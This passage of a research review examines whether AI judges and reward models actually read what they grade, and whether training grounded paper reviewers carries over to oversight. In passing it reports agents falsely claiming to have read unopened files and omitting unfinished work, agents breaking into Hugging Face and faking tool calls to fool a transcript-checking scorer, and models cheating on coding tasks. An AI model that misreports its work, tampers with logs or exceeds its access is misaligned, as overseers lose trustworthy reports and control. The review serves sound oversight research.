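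Chen and colleagues conclude that judges detect when a claim covers more cases but often miss when it becomes more certain. Detection rates differed by 12 percentage points on average, in the same direction for all seven judges. One exception is the removal of a condition, which they count as a change in certainty but which judges detected more often than a widened population. The clearest weakness is with hedges and intensifiers, and a judge that overlooks these is poorly suited to checking a summary that turns "may reduce errors" into "reduces errors".

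Relevant edits changed the verdict almost six times as often as neutral ones, so an R of 0.319 doesn't mean that the judges ignored the claims. A judge might also lower its score without crossing the cut-off. However, R counts every change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction.

Ordinary tests of judges measure agreement with existing labels, so they can miss a judge that doesn't read what it grades. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors given only surface features, such as length, and reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections. In RewardBench, a widely used test, choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. A judge can therefore get part of its score without doing the task, as with the text-only model that outscored radiologists.

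### How far a reward depends on the prompt

A reward model is a judge that developers train to give a single number, r(x, y), to an answer y to a prompt x. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In the standard method, the probability that answer A is better than answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

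Training a reward model widens the gap between its scores for the preferred answer and the other answer. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the model can do this without using the prompt. Each pair of answers normally appears with only one prompt, so the model can reduce its training error by learning to recognise better-looking answers.

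Mao and colleagues tested whether a reward model uses the prompt when it scores answers. They took pairs of answers from the training data of a reward model that did well on common benchmarks, and replaced the prompts with others from the same data. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred near their original values. They also built training data in which an added instruction, such as a request for the shortest possible response, reversed which answer was better. After ordinary training on this data, the model's preferences still came mostly from the answers alone.

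Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, seem to find the opposite. They had seven reward models score each answer with its own prompt and with four wrong ones. Depending on the model, the wrong prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, and 88% to 99% of the answers scored highest with their own prompt, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Both results can be true, because one concerns the gap between two answers' scores and the other concerns the scores themselves. Suppose two answers score 5 and 3 with their own prompt and 1 and −1 with a wrong one. Each score drops by 4, so the model clearly responds to the mismatch, but the gap is still 2. As in the swap test on GPT-4's feedback, a model can pass just by detecting the topic. A reward model may detect that an answer is off topic and still choose between two relevant answers by their length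 or polish.

Wrong prompts on related tasks are a harder test, and they still lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ran a removal test, in which they replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction. The correlation between the average score of the answers to a prompt and their average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. When they removed the earlier turns of a conversation, scores for the final answer changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations. The models were evidently using more than the answer, though a trivial format change could weaken the effect. For most of the main models, leaving out the end-of-text marker reduced the penalty for a wrong prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations.

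### Rewards for work on long documents

These reward models worked with short texts. The longest input in the prompt-swapping experiment was 3,746 tokens, and Liu and colleagues limited both prompts and answers to 2,048 tokens in training. A 15,000-word paper has roughly 20,000 tokens. A reward model that detects a mismatched question may still fail to use most of a paper, just as models that find single facts in long texts often misjudge claims about the whole text.

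A counterfactual edit could test whether a reward model checks a summary against the paper. Suppose a summary of the spam-filter paper says that the error rate for German mail was 4%. The tester scores the summary with the original paper, then changes the figure to 14% wherever it appears in the paper and scores the same summary again. If the model is checking the paper, the score should fall more than it does after a neutral edit of the same size. The tester can repeat this with the figure on different pages. If the score falls when the figure is on page two but not when it is on page nine, the model is probably not checking page nine, and training on its scores would do little to discourage summaries that get page nine wrong.

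## Training models to ground their comments, and whether it carries over to oversight

Developers can train a model to comment on documents by having it imitate human comments, or by scoring its comments and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Either method can make the comments more generic.

### How imitation makes comments generic

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to reproduce human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers, and used their own formula to track how specific its reviews were. In the two versions that wrote a review directly from a paper or extracts of it, specificity fell over 2,000 training steps (about two passes through the data). In one example, the model wrote after 500 steps that a paper proposed "a simple and efficient differentiable data generation pipeline". After 2,000 steps, it wrote that the paper was well written and the method technically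 sound.

A developer who watched only the usual quality measures could have missed this. On ICLR papers, the trained version that read extracts scored 79 for similarity to the closest human review, and an untrained model given the same extracts scored 68.

Gao and colleagues explain the decline as a kind of averaging. Reviewers of the same paper raise different points, and the model can't tell from the paper which reviewer to imitate. Suppose 30 of 100 reviews include a request for more baselines and every other objection appears only once. A model that has learned these frequencies gives that request a far higher probability than any other objection, so it will usually write the request.

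Their remedy was to give the model a list of questions that each review should answer. During training, another model derived the questions from the human review. For a new paper, a separately trained model writes them from the paper. With these questions, specificity rose during training. Part of the rise could come from questions that name the paper's topic, since the formula also rewards topic words.

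Imitation probably does more harm when a model wrote the reviews in the training data. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 papers. They then trained four successors on 2024 reviews, with a different share from the first model for each successor (0%, 33%, 66% or 100%).

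| Measure | No generated reviews | 33% generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.579 |
| Share of papers rated 3 out of 10 | 20.1% | 8.9% | 11.2% |

The second row matters most for engagement, because reviews that depend less on the paper should differ less from paper to paper. The drop is only about 5%, but most of it had already occurred at 33%. Detection software labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, so a developer who trains on recent reviews without filtering them may not be far from the 33% condition. However, those reviews presumably came from many models and prompts, so training on them should narrow the results less than training on a single model's reviews.

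Ho and colleagues also publish two model-written reviews of one paper on video generation. The model trained only on generated reviews writes repeatedly that the results "are not convincing enough". The model trained only on official reviews names a rival method that the paper should have included in its comparisons, but it also writes that the paper lacks a detailed discussion of its limitations and applications, a criticism that would fit almost any paper.

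### What graders may reward by mistake

Scoring a model's own comments avoids the averaging problem, but the result depends on what the grader can check. Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why agents claim to have read files they never opened, but they tested neither.

In the first case, graders see a convincing final report and can't tell whether the agent did the work. A report that admits a gap may then get a lower score than one that claims completeness, so training would discourage honesty. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which an assertive tone made answers seem more factual to human raters without making them more accurate. They also note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders having rewarded attempts that looked successful.

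In the second case, the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Finishing a task and saying it was finished therefore always went together in training, and they diverge only when the model faces 240 proofs. Giving the grader access to the log would address the first problem. The second also requires training tasks long enough that models leave some of the work undone.

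Relying on access to the log has its own risk, because a model may tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

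### A reviewer that must cite its own notes

Fang and colleagues designed ProReviewer to make each criticism traceable to something the system had read. It reviews a paper in about 20 steps:

1. The model starts with the title, the table of contents and an empty log.
2. At each step, it opens one section or searches the paper for a phrase. Only the latest text stays in its context, so anything it will need later has to go into the log.
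3. It logs claims by the authors, open questions and notes, each with the section it came from.
4. As it reads on, it updates these entries. A claim can be unverified, supported, weak or invalid, and a question can be open, partly answered or resolved.
5. It adds strengths and weaknesses to an outline. Each must cite log entries, and the software rejects any point that cites none or cites an entry that doesn't exist.
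6. When the model finishes, the software turns the outline into the review.

One paper in the test claimed in its abstract to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene in under 10 seconds. ProReviewer logged the claim as unverified and noted that the abstract gave neither the hardware nor the number of images. It then searched the paper for the missing details and found only the hardware used for training. The final review lists the unsupported speed claim as a weakness and cites the log entries behind it. The claim's final status in the log, "invalid", is too strong, because the paper didn't support the claim but contained nothing that showed it to be false.

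In the first of two training stages, the 8-billion-parameter model imitated 31,312 review steps that a much larger model had produced for 1,485 papers. The larger model received each paper with a human review of it and had to reconstruct an investigation that could have led to that review, so it had the criticisms before it wrote the log. Training on such examples may lead a model to collect evidence for a conclusion it already has.

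In the second stage, the model wrote its own reviews and received a reward with four parts:

| Part | What earns or loses reward | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | A penalty for malformed commands, for citing missing log entries, or for finishing before reading all the main sections | Software |
| Completeness | A summary, a strength, a weakness and a score are present | Software |
| Quality | Half for technical depth, half for grounding | An LLM judge |
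| Score | 1 − (distance from the average human score) / 9 | Software |

The quality part was added after the first phase and had twice the weight of each of the other parts. When all the parts had equal weight, the grounding score was 0.55 instead of 0.64.

The penalty for finishing early addresses the fault that Smyth and colleagues found in agents with large folders, at least for whole sections. The score part requires little engagement, since the training papers had an average rating of 5.2 and a model that gave every paper a 5 would probably do well on it.

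### What the log and the training each added

Three automatic judges scored the reviews on a scale from 0 to 1. Fang and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Grounding | Average of five measures | Reviews in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.64 | 0.57 | 98.7% |
| Free-form reasoning instead of the log | 0.26 | 0.35 | 98.8% |
| Log kept, review written in one pass | 0.52 | 0.44 | 99.5% |
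| Imitation stage only | 0.23 | 0.19 | 29.2% |
| No training | 0.19 | 0.13 | 27.8% |

Without the log, grounding fell from 0.64 to 0.26. On the underlying five-point scale, that is a drop from about 3.6 to about 2, the level at which authors must guess both which passage a comment refers to and what is wrong with it.

The last two rows make training look more effective than it was, because most of the reviews in them had format errors. Among reviews in a valid format, the average was 0.32 without training, 0.43 after imitation and 0.58 for the full system. Training therefore improved the reviews, but much of the rise from 0.13 to 0.57 came from learning to issue valid commands.

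Fang and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier system, ReviewRL, on the same base model, with the same training stages and reward functions. The rebuilt system scored 0.51 for grounding and 0.49 on average, so the reward alone doesn't explain ProReviewer's results. The reward may still have helped, since DeepReview and CycleReviewer, which learned only by imitation on the same base model, scored 0.22 and 0.28 for grounding.

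The design also works without training. When Fang and colleagues gave the same procedure as a prompt to a model with 397 billion parameters, its reviews scored 0.71 for grounding, higher than those of the trained small model. At least part of the grounding therefore comes from the procedure the software imposes, and a model might lose that grounding on other tasks that don't use the procedure.

The judges disagreed about how large the advantage was. RevUtil's trained scorer gave ProReviewer 0.80 for grounding. GPT-5.4 nano gave it 0.50 and gave AgentReview, a rival that ran on the larger model, 0.61. But in blind comparisons on 50 papers, five experienced reviewers preferred ProReviewer's grounding to every rival's. Ratings fitted to these comparisons imply that the reviewers would prefer ProReviewer's grounding to ReviewRL's about four times in five.

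### Auditing the chain from paper to review

For 30 papers, two experts took two strengths and two weaknesses from each review and compared each one with the log entries it cited. They then compared those entries with the paper.

The cited entries supported 118 of the 120 points (98.3%), and 150 of the 172 entries were faithful to the paper (87.2%). For 101 points (84.2%), the cited entries both supported the point and were faithful to the paper. Most errors therefore arose when the model read the paper and wrote its notes, not when it turned the notes into a review. Some came from misread tables, often ones with merged or multi-level headings, and others from explanations the model added that were not in the paper. In a separate check of 30 updated entries, one marked a question as resolved by citing a table that doesn't exist.

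Faithful notes don't guarantee a useful criticism. One paper reported that its method got worse on long sequences, explained why and described a fix. ProReviewer recorded this in its notes and listed it as a weakness, adding only that the fix requires an extra training step. The point passed both checks, although nearly all of it came from the paper itself. Half of the audited points were strengths, which can pass simply by restating the paper.

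The audit also has no comparison group, since the other systems keep no such log. It tested whether the notes support the review, but not whether changing the paper would have changed the review. ProReviewer's higher detection rate for planted errors (27%, against 17% for ReviewRL) is better evidence that its reviews depend on the paper's content.

### Learning the look of grounding

A model trained on a judge's grounding scores can learn to sound grounded. The invented comment about Table 4 of the spam-filter paper would get full marks on the scale that Fang and colleagues used for evaluation, and on RevUtil's, unless the judge looked for the table. ProReviewer's citation rule blocks references to missing log entries, but it checks only that an entry exists, not its content.

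The evaluation used different judge models from the one that supplied the reward, which protects against tricks that fool only one judge. It protects less against a weakness in the criteria, because both the reward and the evaluation include grounding and technical depth. The RevUtil scorer's results show what such a weakness could look like. It gave ProReviewer 0.80 for grounding but only 0.16 for verifiability (whether claims are backed by reasons), which suggests comments that identify a passage precisely but offer little support for the criticism. The other two judges gave it 0.42 and 0.61 for verifiability.

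ProReviewer's gains can't be only in appearance, because naming a table doesn't help a model report an error planted in it. But a high grounding score doesn't guarantee good error detection. TreeReview, running on the larger model, scored 0.66 for grounding, slightly higher than ProReviewer, but reported fewer of the planted errors (19%). Developers who continued training on the same reward would therefore need to keep running tests that a model can't pass without the paper.

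### What carrying over to oversight would mean

Such training would be more valuable if it also improved oversight. A test of this would measure whether training a model to comment on documents makes it better at checking other models' work on kinds of task that were not in the training.

There is some reason to expect that training models to ground their comments will carry over to oversight. A reviewer that records a claim, finds the evidence and compares the two is doing what an overseer must do with an agent's report. In the test with replaced internet standards, the judges often skipped that comparison and accepted an incomplete record, even though they had both texts in front of them.

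Overseeing work also differs from reviewing papers. An overseer often gives one verdict instead of a list of comments, and the work may be code or a folder of files with no abstract or results section. The author may be a model whose training rewarded work that looked finished. Learning where conference papers usually go wrong would do little to prepare a model for any of this.

No published study seems to test the claim directly. The nearest evidence comes from models trained to criticise answers, to give advice, or to admit that something is missing.

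### Critics outside their training tasks

In 2022, OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who had the critiques found more flaws. In 2024, it trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code, partly on bugs that people had inserted. CriticGPT also found errors in answers that did not involve code, which is an early sign of transfer, though from training on code rather than documents.

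*Critique-RL* (2025) reports a newer test in which a model revised its answers after reading comments from a separate critic trained on mathematics. The share of correct answers rose from 84.6% to 86.6% on familiar kinds of problem, and from 21.6% to 30.4% on TheoremQA, which also covers physics, finance and engineering.

The critic's verdicts on whether an answer was right carried over much less well. They were correct 93% of the time on the familiar problems, but only 51% of the time on TheoremQA. About 78% of the original answers there were wrong, so a critic that rejected every answer would have done better. The comments improved the answers, but anyone who relied on the verdicts would have accepted many wrong answers.

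In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Caddie without telling it what good advice looks like. At a random point in a task, the critic wrote 16 pieces of advice. An agent then continued the task once with each piece, which earned a reward if the agent succeeded. Training updated the critic but not the agent.

They trained separate critics on questions that require facts from several texts, one with 20 supplied passages per question and another with Wikipedia searches. With the supplied passages, the agent's success rate was 21.6% without a critic, 23.3% with an untrained critic and 46.9% with the trained one. With Wikipedia searches, the rates were 10.4%, 16.1% and 21.1%.

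Polezhaev and colleagues then tried both critics on tasks they had not trained on, including customer service for a shop and an airline:

| Agent and task | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained on supplied passages | Trained on Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent, web research | 27.0% | 28.9% | 29.1% | 34.4% |
| Small agent, shop | 44.7% | 42.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| Small agent, airline | 31.3% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
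| Larger agent, web research | 48.8% | 46.1% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Larger agent, shop | 50.3% | 53.8% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Larger agent, airline | 74.4% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

The untrained critic is the fairest comparison, because any second opinion might help. Compared with it, the critic trained on supplied passages gained 23.6 percentage points on its own task but an average of only 2.2 on the six new combinations. The critic trained on Wikipedia search gained 5.1 points on its own task and an average of 4.8 on the new combinations.

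The first critic's training was more like reading a given document, and it carried over less. Each test had only 20 to 64 tasks, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern is a reason not to judge transfer by the size of the gain on the training task.

Caddie is only indirect evidence about oversight, since it gives advice and nobody scored it on finding faults. Polezhaev and colleagues acknowledge that on short tasks a critic trained this way could solve the problem itself and pass on the answer. A trained critic can also do serious harm outside its own domain. When they tested Agent-RRM, which other researchers had trained to assess and score an agent's steps, it reduced the larger agent's success on the airline tasks from 74.4% to 49.4%.

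### Training models to admit what is missing

OpenAI's training of GPT-5 is closer to oversight in one respect, because it concerns whether a model's reports on its own work are honest. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded responses that acknowledged this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access. In others, the tools returned errors or the request lacked a necessary image.

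GPT-5 did much better than o3 on tests that resembled this training. It gave deceptive answers less often about missing charts and on impossible coding tasks, where the rate fell from 47% to 17%. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that are unanswerable for various reasons. GPT-5 recognised 53% of these, and o3 recognised 44%. These results are consistent with limited transfer, but the two models differ in many other ways and the benchmarks may differ in difficulty.

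The improvement was also fragile. Invented answers about missing charts returned, and OpenAI reports that deception on coding tasks rose from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 25.6% with GPT-5.2. It describes some of these cases as arguably benign, because the task wrongly assumed that a program existed and the model tried in good faith to build it.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after this training, and they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The counts that Smyth and colleagues publish allow a comparison with the other nine models:

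| Report on an incomplete review | GPT-5.6 models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a full reading | 48.4% | 54.6% |
| Did not mention the gap | 45.2% | 20.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 6.4% | 24.9% |

Judging by the last row, rewarding admissions does not appear to have taught a general habit of reporting unfinished work. The GPT-5.6 models made slightly fewer explicit false claims than the others but far more often failed to mention what they had left undone. The training tasks were impossible, whereas every file in these reviews was available, so the models may have learned to report work they couldn't do but not work they could have done and didn't.

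These figures don't prove that the training failed to transfer. Nobody has tested a GPT-5.6 model without this training, and that model might have misled users even more. OpenAI may also have changed the training between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. The comparison with other companies' models can't separate the effect of this training from the effects of other differences between the models.

Other work suggests that the effects of this kind of training can stay confined to one setting. Smyth and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. Standard safety training removed the misbehavior in tests that resembled chat conversations, but not in tests where the models worked as agents.

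### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would start with several copies of one model and give each the same amount of training:

| Copy | Training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Commenting on papers, with a reward for reporting a planted fault and a penalty for reporting it when the paper is intact | (the training under test) |
| B | Commenting on the same papers, with a reward from a judge that reads only the comment | Learning to sound specific |
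| C | An unrelated task, such as mathematics | Extra training of any kind |

Copy A can earn its reward reliably only by using the paper. Copy B can earn its reward by inventing a Table 4.

All three copies would then check other models' work on tasks outside the training, such as code changes, contract summaries and reports by agents that had left files unread. Each faulty item would have a matching sound version, and the testers would count the faults caught and the false alarms. They would give every copy the same short prompt, without ProReviewer's log, to measure what the model had learned rather than what the software imposed. A second round with the log would show whether the procedure itself also helps on these tasks.

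If A caught more faults than B and C at the same false-alarm rate, that would support the claim. If A and B improved equally, the benefit would probably come from practice at writing criticism, not from grounding. If A did better only on new papers, its skill would be specific to papers.

The testers would need nearly 400 faults per copy to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would need somewhat fewer if every copy checked the same items. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs of the same training can produce models that differ by more than this effect.
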